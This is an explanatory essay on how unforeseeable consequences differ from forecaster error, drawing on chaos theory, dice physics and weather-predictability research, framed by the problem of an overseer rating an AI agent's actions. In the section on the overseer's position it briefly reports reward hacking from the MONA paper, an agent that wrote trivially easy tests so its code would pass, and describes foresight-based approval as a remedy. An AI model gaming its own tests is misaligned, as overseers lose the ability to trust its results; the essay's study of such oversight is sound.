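# Unforeseeable consequences and forecaster error: which limits an overseer judging an AI agent's actions?

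## What separates a consequence no one could foresee from one a better forecaster would catch?

A prediction about an action's consequences can fail because the result depended on something nobody could have measured or worked out in time, or because the forecaster missed something a better-informed or more skilful one would have caught. Physicists, meteorologists and statisticians have studied this difference for decades, under several names. It matters to anyone who has to judge an action before its results are in, which now includes people who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems by rating what the systems do.

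Suppose a coding agent, an AI program that edits software on its own, renames a database field. Within minutes the company's payment service goes down because an old billing script still uses the field's former name. A careful reviewer who searched the code for that name would have found the script. Now suppose there is no such script, but a power supply in the data centre fails just as the change ships and takes the payment service down. The log shows a change followed by an outage in both cases, but a better reviewer would have stopped the change only in the first, since no reviewer had any reason to stop it in the second.

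### The terms

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, made beforehand and often given as a probability. The information set is everything the forecaster knows at that moment. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines has a smaller information set than one who searches the whole codebase. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that enlarging the set never makes an ideal forecast worse on average, and makes it better unless the extra information leaves the forecast unchanged. An ideal forecast draws exactly the right conclusion from what the forecaster knows, but a tired reviewer with ten thousand more lines to read may well do worse than before.

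Lead time is the gap between making a forecast and the moment it is about. Forecasts usually get worse as lead time grows, and the point at which they become no better than the long-run average is the predictability horizon. The test of comparing a forecast with that average goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, and Tippett and DelSole's *What is predictability?* illustrates it with a picnic. In April, nobody can say whether it will rain on a 4 July picnic in Nyack, New York. Rain fell there on 33% of the 4 Julys from 1991 to 2020, so 33% is a reasonable forecast, but it would be the same for any year. Because it gives no information specific to this year, the picnic weather is unpredictable in the paper's sense.

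A single forecasting horizon is a simplification, though, because predictability can fall and then rise again further ahead. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, analyzes a mathematical series with a twelve-step cycle, like the months of a year. Catt's measure of how much today's value helps predict a later one is 0.14 at one step ahead, about 0.0004 at six and 0.49 at twelve.

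The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability given stated information. The realised outcome is what happens, luck included. Suppose the renamed field saves 100 hours of work if all goes well and loses 500 hours if the service breaks. Suppose also that one rename in ten hits a forgotten script, which always breaks the service, and that each rename carries a 1% chance of an unrelated outage. A reviewer who has searched the code and found nothing faces a 1% risk, so the expected value is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 500, or 94 hours. Without a search, the risk is 10.9% and the expected value is about 35 hours. If the search has turned up a script, the expected value is −500 hours. The expected value therefore depends on what the reviewer knows, while the realised outcome is either 100 hours gained or 500 lost.

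### Chance and ignorance

Meteorologists distinguish intrinsic from practical predictability. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses "intrinsic predictability" to mean how well one could predict with a nearly perfect model and a nearly perfect initial condition, the estimated present state from which a forecast starts. Practical predictability is how well one can predict with existing models and measurements. Better satellites and computers extend practical predictability, but nothing extends intrinsic predictability, because small errors in the initial condition grow. Encyclopedia.pub quotes Lorenz's 1982 version, in which the atmosphere's instability sets an upper bound on predictability and the observed skill of working forecasts sets a lower bound.

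Intrinsic unpredictability is the uncertainty that would remain even for the best possible forecaster with the best obtainable measurements. Any further uncertainty is forecaster error. The term doesn't imply blame, since even a weather service using the best instruments of its day has plenty of forecaster error.

Statisticians make a similar distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the origins of the words as the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek for knowledge. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, give the engineer's working rule that uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (another word for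 aleatoric) if not. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore corresponds roughly to intrinsic unpredictability, and epistemic uncertainty to forecaster error.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only roughly matches the one between unforeseeable consequences and forecaster error, and treating them as the same can mislead. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance left in an outcome once the chosen input variables are fixed, and call everything else epistemic. By that definition, the forgotten billing script counts as chance for any reviewer whose inputs do not include the rest of the code, though that uncertainty is hardly intrinsic. The two distinctions match only when the inputs include everything anyone could have obtained.

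Some uncertainty remains no matter how much of the usual data a forecaster collects. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case with as much uncertainty as one fair coin toss, which no amount of ordinary data reduces but a single observation of another kind removes. It argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which observations one can make. In the case of the renamed field, a reviewer could learn from a thousand other renames how often such changes go wrong, but would still need to run one search to find out whether a forgotten script depends on this field.

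The two kinds of uncertainty also mix. Engineers who design a building for wind treat the wind as random, but they estimate how random it is from past records. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* points out that their description of the randomness therefore includes some uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

The mathematics of scoring makes the separation exact, at least on paper. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster pays a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what then happens, in units called nats. Giving 50% to an event that occurs costs 0.69 nats; giving it 1% costs 4.6. Catt shows that the average penalty is the sum of two parts: the uncertainty that remains even if one uses the information set perfectly, and an extra charge for using it badly. Since "remains" here means "remains for someone with that information set", comparing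 the forecaster's own set with the fullest one obtainable splits the penalty once more:

average penalty = H(full) + [H(own) − H(full)] + misuse

H is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome given the information in brackets. H(full) is the intrinsic uncertainty, which remains even with full information. The other two terms measure missing information and misuse of the available information, and together they make up forecaster error.

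In the rename example, a reviewer never searches the code and gives every change a 1% chance of breaking the service. The average penalty is 0.511 nats, of which 0.050 is intrinsic. Another 0.294 comes from not searching, and 0.167 comes from overconfidence, because even without a search the reviewer could have known that about one rename in nine breaks the service. Forecaster error therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the penalty. Calculating this split requires the true probabilities, which are unknown for real events and hard to estimate.

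### Unforeseeable by whom?

The assumption that nobody could have foreseen the outage was a simplification. A technician watching the voltage on that power supply might have known the day before that it was about to fail, but would probably have had no idea a month earlier. Yet the operator of a large data centre can predict fairly well how many power supplies will fail in a year, and stocks spares accordingly.

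Whether a consequence is unforeseeable depends on the forecaster, the measurements available, the lead time and the level of detail required. In weather forecasting, the last two matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit for predicting day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes at about 10 days, and see much less scope for improving predictions of small-scale phenomena like thunderstorms. Seasonal averages can be predictable further ahead. Tippett and DelSole note that the state of the tropical Pacific (the El Niño and La Niña cycle) gives information about a whole winter's temperature and rainfall, which is different from predicting the weather on a particular day.

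Whether someone can predict a die roll depends on how precisely they can measure the throw. To a player, each face has one chance in six. But a die obeys Newton's laws, and Strzalko, Grabski and colleagues (2011) calculated in *How Chaotic (or Random) Is the Dice Throw?* that almost every starting state of the throw is surrounded by a small but nonzero region of similar states that all end on the same face. Anyone who can measure the die's position, speed and spin precisely enough to place the throw within that region can predict the result. The region is usually tiny, and a throw with many bounces requires still more precision.

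Dimitriadis, Koutsoyiannis and Tzouka (2015), in *Predictability in dice motion*, tested how far ahead they could predict the motion of a real die. They painted each face a different colour, dropped or threw the die into a white box 123 times, and filmed it at 120 frames a second. They used the colours visible from above to work out the die's orientation in each frame, then tried to predict its orientation a little later. Their predictions were good for about a tenth of a second. With the same models, predictions were good for about ten minutes for rainfall and an hour for wind speed.

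*Windows of predictability in dice motion* (Dimitriadis, Tzouka and Koutsoyiannis, 2013), an earlier presentation of the experiment, shows some advantage over guessing the average state for up to about one second, in throws that lasted between one and nine seconds. These figures slightly overstate a forecaster's skill because the team, looking for an upper limit, fitted two of its three models to the same throws it then predicted. The presentation also shows that how far ahead the die can be predicted changes during a throw, with the next frame becoming nearly certain as the die loses energy.

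*Dice Rolls are Not Completely Random* (Inside Science, 2012) reports on a related study that used a camera running at 1,500 frames a second. One of the researchers, Tomasz Kapitaniak, admitted that he did not know how to use the results in a casino. A player can be right to call a roll random while a physicist is right to call it predictable, because they have different information.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic depends on the observer, but for a given observer, lead time and level of detail, a better camera either would or would not help predict the die, and that is usually what one wants to know. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the distinction is a false dichotomy because the die's uncertainty is both. Some chance also differs from that of dice, since completely accurate prediction is impossible even in theory in quantum mechanics,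 as the Hong Kong Observatory's *Does God play dice?* explains.

### The overseer's position

An AI agent is a system that takes actions to complete a task, such as editing code or filling in forms, rather than only answering questions. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat highly rewarded behaviour. The overseer is the person, sometimes aided by tools, who judges the agent's actions, and whose judgement is used to train the agent or to decide which actions to allow. The obvious thing to reward is results, but if they are measured imperfectly, an agent can earn high reward through behaviour its designer would not want. This is called reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to write tests for a program and then the program itself. When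 trained on the results, it learned to write tests so simple that they were trivial to pass.

Farquhar and colleagues propose foresight-based approval, in which the overseer predicts how useful an action will be and that prediction becomes the reward, fixed before anyone sees what the action leads to. The overseer may think for as long as necessary, consult prediction markets or commission whole research projects, but may not use the actual outcome. An agent trained this way gains nothing from a plan whose point the overseer cannot see, whether the plan is a harmful scheme or a brilliant idea. The standard example of a brilliant one is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues say that no human overseer could have predicted how advantageous it was.

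Go has no dice or hidden pieces, so everything AlphaGo needed to find Move 37 was on the board. An overseer who marked the move down would have made a forecaster error. An overseer who approved a sound database change just before the power failed would not have. Overseers who reward agents on foresight will face both situations. If forecaster error is the main limit on them, more time, better tools or a sharper reviewer can improve their judgments, but none of these helps with intrinsic unpredictability.

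## Why can small differences make the future unpredictable?

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that weather simulated on a computer can be as sensitive to its starting state as a thrown die. Two of his runs began from almost the same numbers but ended with different weather. *The coyote who found chaos* (2026) describes how he checked the punched paper tape and restarted the program, and the same thing happened again. Mathematicians now call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and it is popularly known as the butterfly effect.

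Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed the effect in a much smaller model, of a layer of fluid heated from below. Three numbers describe the fluid. X is the strength of its circulation, Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the temperature, from bottom to top, departs from a straight line. Three equations give the rate at which each number changes:

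dX/dt = −10X + 10Y

dY/dt = −XZ + 28X − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

The equations are deterministic, so the present values fix all the later ones. They contain no random term, and the heating never varies. Lorenz started from X = 0, Y = 1 and Z = 0. After an early burst, the circulation swung around a steady state, a little more widely each time, until about step 1,650. Then it began to reverse direction at irregular intervals, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after several. In *Three Kinds of Butterfly Effects within Lorenz Models*, Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2022) ran the same equations twice from that start, adding one ten-billionth to Y the second time. The two runs were very close at first and very different later.

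Lorenz also gave a general reason to expect small differences to grow. The three numbers stay within fixed limits, so the system must eventually come extremely close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would roughly repeat its past from then on. So if a system never settles into repetition, small differences in it must grow.

Lorenz was careful about applying this to the real atmosphere, because nobody has watched it for long enough to be sure that it never repeats. But he pointed out that if two past states of the weather looked identical to every instrument and different weather followed them, no forecasting scheme could have been right both times. This holds whether or not the atmosphere is deterministic, and for any forecaster, however skilful, who has only those instruments. Lorenz could not work out from the theory how far ahead forecasts would start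 to fail. He wrote that, based on the theory alone, it could be a few days or a few centuries.

### How fast errors grow

In Lorenz's model, each peak in Z almost exactly determines the next peak. Lorenz replaced that relation with a simpler rule for numbers between 0 and 1. If the number is below one half, double it; otherwise, double it and subtract the result from 2. Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, repeating forever. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.392, 0.784, and the gap between the two sequences doubles at every step. After nine steps, the first sequence is at 0.4 and the second is at 0.912, so a starting difference of 0.001 has grown to 0.512, more than half of the whole range.

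The Lyapunov exponent, usually written λ, is the average rate at which such small differences grow. For a small initial error,

error after time t ≈ initial error × exp(λt)

With Lorenz's rule, the error doubles at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent λ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 per step. A positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos in a system whose values stay within limits.

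A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate. Putting the tolerated error on the left of the formula, writing T for the time when this happens and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose that errors double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day, and that the user can tolerate an error a thousand times larger than the initial one. The horizon is then about 20 days. If new instruments make the initial error ten times smaller, the horizon grows by about 6.6 days, to 26.6 days. Each further tenfold reduction adds the same amount. Forecasting a year ahead would require an initial error about 10<sup>52</sup> times smaller than the original.

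So the forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with the precision of measurement, and each equal extension requires a larger gain in precision than the last. But by this formula, someone who can measure precisely enough can forecast as far ahead as they like.

The formula works only while the error is small, since an error cannot outgrow the range of the system. It also relies on an average. In *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz-Modell*, Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith (1995) study error doubling in Lorenz's model and warn that average doubling times are not necessarily typical. The physicist Tim Palmer (2024) makes the same point in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, using a small ring of possible starting states. The ring does not grow at all from one part of the 1963 model, but from another part it spreads so far that no prediction is possible.

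Not every small difference leads to a large one, and in a chaotic system later events can reverse an outcome. People often explain chaos with the rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. Shen and colleagues report that Lorenz disliked the comparison because the rhyme implies that no later small event will reverse the outcome.

### When better measurement stops helping

In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz proposed that some fluids are much less predictable than his three equations. A storm system a thousand kilometres wide contains clouds, and the clouds contain smaller eddies. According to Palmer's account of Lorenz's 1972 talk, errors in the storm's position and strength double in about three days. Errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. An error in the smallest eddies soon makes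 the forecast of those eddies worthless, then spoils the forecast of the next largest features, and eventually spoils the forecast of the storm.

Measuring finer detail therefore delays the forecast's failure only by the time the error needs to grow through the newly measured scale, and that time is shorter at smaller scales. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) explain in *Atmospheric predictability* how Lorenz quantified this. He sorted the motions into bands, each half the size of the one before, and calculated when the error in each band would reach its maximum. The gaps between those times shrank by a constant factor from band to band.

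A short calculation gives the same factor. Assume that the time an error takes to pass through a band depends only on the size of the eddies and on how much energy they carry. If k is the wavenumber (which doubles when the size halves) and E(k) is the energy at that wavenumber, the only combination of the two with the units of time is

time ∝ 1 / √(k³ × E(k))

In three-dimensional turbulence, E(k) falls off roughly as k<sup>−5/3</sup>, so the time falls off as k<sup>−2/3</sup>. Each halving of size therefore multiplies the time gained by 2<sup>−2/3</sup>, or about 0.63. Writing τ for the time at the largest scale and adding up all the bands gives

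T = τ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ

If τ were five days, the horizon could never exceed about 13.5 days. The four largest bands would account for 11.4 of those days, and perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add only about two more. Palmer gives a simpler version for a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes. If each halving of the box size adds half as much forecast time as the previous one, a model that can forecast 7 days ahead can never forecast more than 14, even on an infinitely powerful computer.

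In ordinary chaos, λ is fixed, and each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same number of days. In Lorenz's 1969 model, errors at smaller scales grow faster, so each further improvement adds less time than the one before, and the total forecast time is finite. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue from the historical record that Lorenz meant this second effect when he spoke of the butterfly. They call it the real butterfly effect to distinguish it from "mere" sensitive dependence.

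Palmer wrote in 2024 that no one knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, really have this property. For two-dimensional flow, mathematicians have proved the opposite, that a forecast can reach any horizon if its initial error is small enough. Leung and colleagues reconcile that proof with Lorenz's result. As a model includes finer motions, the permissible initial error shrinks exponentially until the model reaches the tiny scales at which viscosity smooths out the flow. Atmospheric models are at least seven or eight orders of magnitude too coarse to reach those scales, so forecasters could not use an unlimited horizon even if one exists in theory.

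Whether the sum is finite also depends on how energy is shared between large and small eddies. If E(k) falls off as k<sup>−3</sup> instead, every band adds the same amount of time and the sum is infinite. Lorenz expected the horizon to be unlimited in that case. Leung and colleagues reran his model and simulated the flow directly, and in both cases the added time still shrank slightly from band to band. They could not explain the disagreement.

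### Objections to the 1969 model

Shen and colleagues doubt that the 1969 model reveals much about the atmosphere. It is linear and omits friction, and small numerical errors can make its calculations inaccurate. It also treats the air as statistically the same everywhere, so it ignores the differences between the tropics and the poles. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* concludes that neither the 1963 nor the 1969 model can give the atmosphere's intrinsic predictability limit, because both lack some atmospheric processes. The familiar two-week limit came from other models in the 1960s, in which errors doubled every five days.

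One of Shen and colleagues' arguments is weaker. They note that each smaller scale adds a positive term to the sum, and find this hard to reconcile with the idea that small disturbances spoil forecasts of large ones. But each term is the time an error takes to spread through one more band of scales. An error that starts at a smaller scale has more bands to spread through, so one would expect the terms to be positive.

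An older objection is that Lorenz combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy pattern that belongs to three-dimensional turbulence. Rotunno and Snyder (2008) addressed this in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, which Leung and colleagues cite as showing that the energy pattern matters much more than the choice of equations. This answers the objection about dimensions, but not the ones about the missing friction and the missing tropics.

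Better evidence for a finite limit comes from models that include more weather processes. In *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability*, Sun and Zhang (2016) simulated idealised storm systems with and without moist convection, the rising of warm, damp air that builds thunderclouds. In the dry version, reducing the initial error kept improving the forecast without limit, as in ordinary chaos. With strong moist convection, each further reduction helped less, which suggests a barrier of the kind Lorenz described. The barrier may therefore exist only in some weather conditions. Palmer, Döring and Seregin also describe the real butterfly effect as intermittent.

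However, *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) finds that in a two-dimensional flow, the interaction of many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable. Today's forecasters may also gain more from reducing large-scale errors than small-scale ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors at the largest scales dominated in forecasts of two winter storms, so regional forecasts may often fail because of these errors, without any error having to grow from the smallest eddies. Sun and Zhang likewise expect most current forecasts to improve if the starting errors shrink, especially the large-scale ones. As long as this is true, much of what goes wrong in a weather forecast is forecaster error.

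Scientists still disagree about whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz's 1972 talk posed the question in its title, which the session chair wrote, but Lorenz left it unanswered. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, answer no, because friction between molecules dominates at the scale of a butterfly. In his reply, Palmer calls their model plausible but says that nobody has rigorously proved or disproved the effect, and he cites work suggesting that large-scale flow may be sensitive even to the motion of single molecules. The argument for a finite forecast horizon requires only errors in the initial condition that are small compared with a storm, which every forecast has, so it does not depend on settling this dispute.

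### What can still be forecast

In Lorenz's doubling rule, someone who knows the starting number to within one thousandth cannot tell where the sequence is after a dozen steps. But for almost every starting number, the values spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the long run, so that person can still predict that the number will be above one half about half of the time and that its average will be close to 0.5. The path of the 1963 model similarly soon settles onto a thin, two-winged surface and stays there, so the range of possible values remains predictable long after it becomes impossible to predict the next reversal.

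Weather services use this sensitivity by running many forecasts, typically about 50, from almost identical initial conditions. If 40 of the 50 runs show heavy rain in a valley, the forecaster can put the chance at roughly 80%. A narrow spread among the runs means that the atmosphere is currently in a predictable state. Lorenz (2005), in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*, measures uncertainty the same way, as the typical distance of the possible states from their average. Palmer describes relief agencies that choose a threshold probability in advance and, when the forecast passes it, send food, medicine and shelter before the storm arrives.

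Probability forecasts have a horizon too. Once errors have grown as large as they can, the runs differ from one another as much as the weather of past years does, and the forecast becomes the long-run average. Leung and colleagues report that probability forecasts and single forecasts lose their skill at broadly the same rate. Longer-range forecasts, such as those that use El Niño, rely mainly on averages and on slow parts of the climate system. Similarly, Buizza and colleagues found in *Living with the butterfly effect* that the monthly forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts have improved most since 2004 for large, slow-moving events.

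Probabilities can also be wrong because the model is flawed. *Diffusion Deviation and Divergence* (2018), the abstract of a talk, argues that flaws in a model's structure can rule out reliable probabilities, much as chaos ruled out exact predictions. Running a perfect model 50 times from slightly different starting points would show how much uncertainty the starting measurements leave, but 50 runs of a flawed model may all share the same mistake, so their results could agree closely and still be wrong.

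### Systems that one has to run

Some systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows their present state and rules perfectly. One example is Rule 110, a simple program called a cellular automaton, which runs on a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on unless both its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off switches on only if its right-hand neighbour is on. *Mastering Uncertainty* (Sornette, 2025) recounts how Stephen Wolfram used cellular automata in the early 2000s to popularise the idea of computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to learn the result is to simulate every step.

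This is a different obstacle from chaos, and a system can have one without the other. Lorenz's doubling rule is chaotic, but his formula gives the value at any step directly from the starting number. Anyone who starts from exactly 0.2 can work out that the thousandth value is 0.8 without computing the 999 before it. Rule 110 has no measurement error to grow, since each cell is plainly on or off, but if Wolfram is right, it has no such shortcut.

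It is unclear whether irreducibility should count as intrinsic unpredictability, because the forecaster has all the information and lacks only computing time. If a copy of the system can run faster than the original, running the copy is a way to forecast. Software developers do something similar when they try out a change on a test system. But if nothing can run faster than the original, even the best possible forecaster has to wait for the result.

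Sornette thinks people make too much of irreducibility. The molecules of air in a room move chaotically, but the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, gives the pressure from the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas, without tracking individual molecules. A system that looks unpredictable at one level of description is often regular at a coarser one. For cellular automata, he cites a 2006 paper on coarse-graining by Israeli and Goldenfeld. He also says that irreducibility reflects a failure to find the right variables. That seems too strong, because which variables are right depends on the question. An engineer can use the gas law to work out whether a tank will burst, but it can't predict where a particular molecule will be in a minute.

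## How far ahead could weather be forecast, and how close are forecasters to that limit?

Meteorologists have measured the difference between intrinsic unpredictability and forecaster error more thoroughly than anyone else. Weather services issue forecasts every day and can check each one within a couple of weeks, so they have decades of scores. Researchers also have simulations detailed enough to stand in for the real atmosphere. They can run one twice from almost the same initial conditions to see how fast a small error grows when there are no other errors.

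### Scoring a forecast

The usual score is the anomaly correlation. Forecasters most often apply it to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This height, typically around five and a half kilometres, shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather. At each point on the map, one subtracts the normal height for the time of year from both the forecast and the observation. If f is the forecast's departure from normal and o is the observed departure, then, summing over all the points,

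anomaly correlation = Σ(f × o) / √(Σf² × Σo²)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast unrelated to the weather scores about 0. Suppose the observed heights at three places are 100 metres above normal, 50 below and 20 above, and the forecast heights were 80 above, 20 below and 40 below. The score is 0.79, because the forecast was roughly right about the two large departures and wrong about the small one.

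Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful if it scores at least 0.6. This threshold is a convention, but a sensible one. If the forecast departures from normal are typically as large as the real ones, and their average square is 1, the average squared error is 2 − 2 × the score. Always predicting normal weather gives an average squared error of 1, which the forecast matches at a score of 0.5. A forecast that scores 0.6 is therefore only modestly better than the long-run average. After the score falls below 0.5, the forecast still contains some information, which a forecaster can use by predicting smaller departures. The score therefore drops to 0.6 somewhat before the predictability horizon.

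Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10 days, the lead time at which forecasts by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) dropped to this score in 2018. Thirty years earlier, forecasts dropped to it at 7 days, so they have gained about one day per decade. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere used to be clearly worse, because it has fewer traditional weather stations, but satellites have almost closed the gap. Hurricane forecasts have improved at a similar rate. In 2016, the US National Hurricane Center's average error in predicting the position of Atlantic storms five days ahead was smaller than its error two days ahead in 1990. The atmosphere presumably did not become easier to predict in those years, so all this progress came from reducing forecaster error.

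### Running a model against itself

A real forecast can go wrong because its initial condition was wrong or because the model was. An identical-twin experiment removes model error by using the same model to produce both the forecast and the "weather" being forecast. Researchers run the model once and treat the result as the truth. Then they change the initial condition slightly, run the model again, and count any difference between the runs as forecast error.

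The first run doesn't have to match the real weather, because the experiment measures only how long the second run stays close to the first. In *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018), for example, the simulated Hurricane Sandy forms in the Caribbean but takes the wrong track after reaching the Bahamas. Predictability ends when the error saturates, meaning it stops growing because the two runs differ as much as two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere for that season.

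Zhang and colleagues applied the method to ECMWF's operational model, which had a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres. They used six start dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. From each date they made ten 20-day runs whose initial conditions differed by as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty, and ten more whose initial conditions differed by a tenth as much. With realistic uncertainty, the anomaly correlation between forecast and observations fell to 0.6 at around 10 days. With a tenth of the uncertainty, it fell to 0.6 at 13 to 15 days. The error levelled off after 10 to 12 days in the first set and 14 to 15 in the second.

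On 8 January 2016, much of northern Europe was more than 5°C colder than normal. ECMWF's model, started 15 days earlier, did not predict the cold. One of the runs with a tiny change to the initial conditions also missed it, and predicted extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were normal or slightly warm. Future instruments probably could not remove an error as small as that change.

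To describe how the error grew, Zhang and colleagues fitted a simple equation, in which ε is the energy of the error as a fraction of its maximum:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

The number a is the rate at which errors in large weather systems amplify themselves, and b is the rate at which small-scale processes such as thunderclouds add new error. The factor (1 − ε) stops the growth when the error reaches its maximum. When the initial error is very small, aε is negligible but b is not, so the error would grow even if it started at zero.

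Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 0.5 and b is 0.001 per day, and that the forecast fails when ε reaches one half. A forecast starting from ε = 0.01 then lasts 8.8 days. Making the initial error ten times smaller, which reduces its energy a hundredfold, extends the forecast to 12.3 days. Removing the initial error altogether extends it only to 12.4 days. If b were zero, every tenfold reduction in the initial error would add about 9.2 days, without limit. In the fitted curves too, reducing the initial ε to one ten-billionth made almost no further difference.

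Smaller improvements in measurement would also help. Zhang and colleagues infer from the same runs that cutting the initial error by about 20% could extend forecasts by one day, and cutting it by half could extend them by two.

### Where the gains stop

Zhang and colleagues tested only two levels of uncertainty. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, tested more levels between current forecasting and near-perfect measurement. For 12 real weather situations between October 2016 and September 2017, they reduced ECMWF's initial uncertainty from 100% to 50%, 20%, 10% and finally 0.1%. Their global model, ICON, had a grid spacing of 40 kilometres, which is too coarse to simulate individual thunderclouds, so they added a scheme that represents the clouds' effects partly at random.

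Perfecting the initial conditions extended the forecast range by 4 to 5 days, and almost all of that gain came from cutting their error to 10% of its original size. Cutting it further, from 10% to 0.1%, added very little. These results agree well with those of Zhang and colleagues, although the two groups used different models, dates and measures of error.

The way errors grow also changes at about the 10% level. With today's uncertainty, the most important errors are in the large-scale rotating flow around highs and lows, and they mainly grow in place. Below that level, early growth comes mostly from latent heat, which water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. These errors spread to larger scales, as in the real butterfly effect. Selz and colleagues conclude that this process sets the intrinsic limit but is unimportant on average at current levels of uncertainty. Forecaster error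 is therefore still the main reason ten-day forecasts go wrong today.

Selz and colleagues warn that some individual forecasts for Europe may be exceptions to this average. *Flow-dependence of the intrinsic predictability limit and its relevance to forecast busts* (Craig and Selz, 2025) describes a later, much larger experiment, with 183 starting dates over two years and 20 runs for each level of uncertainty. Craig and Selz found much less room for improvement in the northern middle latitudes in summer than in winter. They had not yet tested the statistical significance of these results and say it is still unclear whether the pattern explains individual forecast failures.

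Craig and Selz found that the forecast limit with near-perfect measurements varies from place to place much as the current limit does. They had expected a different pattern because different processes start the errors in the two cases. The patterns are probably similar because the fast error growth from clouds lasts only about a day, after which errors grow through the same large-scale flow as in today's forecasts. If so, better measurements would extend forecasts most in the places and seasons where they are already good, and least where they are poor.

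### Longer limits, and predictable storms

Judt's simulations suggest a somewhat longer limit. His model had a grid spacing of 4 kilometres, fine enough to simulate most large thunderclouds directly. He ran it once for 20 days from 20 October 2012, then ran three copies that started on different dates and were altered only by random noise in the temperature, typically a hundredth of a degree. The error was the difference between these copies and the original run. At first its energy doubled in less than an hour, mainly in rain clouds. After about two days, the error grew with the large storm systems of the middle latitudes, and its energy doubled roughly every 1.6 days until it levelled off on day 17.

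Only one of the three copies ran long enough to reach that point, so Judt prefers to give the limit as two to three weeks. His figure is also for the whole globe, while the others are for the middle latitudes. And it marks when the error stopped growing, which happens after a forecast has stopped being useful. Selz and colleagues, for example, measured the time until the error in the winds reached half of their normal variance. The gain from better measurements is easier to compare between such studies than the total length of the forecast.

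Judt also compares two imaginary forecasters. One knows everything about the present atmosphere except for slight random noise, while the other knows only the large weather systems. He estimates that the first could forecast at most two days further ahead than the second.

The follow-up study, *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions* (2020), divided the same simulations by latitude. The limit was a little over two weeks in the middle latitudes and polar regions, but in the tropics it was more than 20 days, the full length of the simulations. Equatorial waves, which are large, slow disturbances that travel along the equator, seem to amplify errors less than middle-latitude storms do. Craig and Selz also find more room for improvement in the tropics, especially over the Indian Ocean. Forecasters cannot get all of that improvement from better measurements,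 because models still represent tropical rain poorly. The 2020 study suggests using finer grids to reduce that model error.

The limit also differs greatly between weather features. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with reduced uncertainty, errors saturated in less than 3 days for features smaller than 200 kilometres, less than 5 days for those below 400, and less than 10 days for those below 1,000. They expect rainfall at a given moment to be much less predictable than the winds they measured.

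But the score can also make the weather look less predictable than it is. In two of Judt's runs, Typhoon Son-Tinh was in almost the same place after seven and a half days and looked much the same. Yet by the usual point-by-point comparison, errors in features roughly the size of a storm had almost saturated by day 5. A forecast may therefore be useful for telling whether a typhoon is coming even when it can't usefully predict the wind at one street corner.

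### Limits calculated inside models

All these estimates of the intrinsic limit come from models, and a twin experiment measures how well one run of a model predicts another. If the model amplifies errors too slowly, the two runs stay close for too long and the experiment overestimates the limit. The result doesn't reveal the overestimate, because both runs have the same fault.

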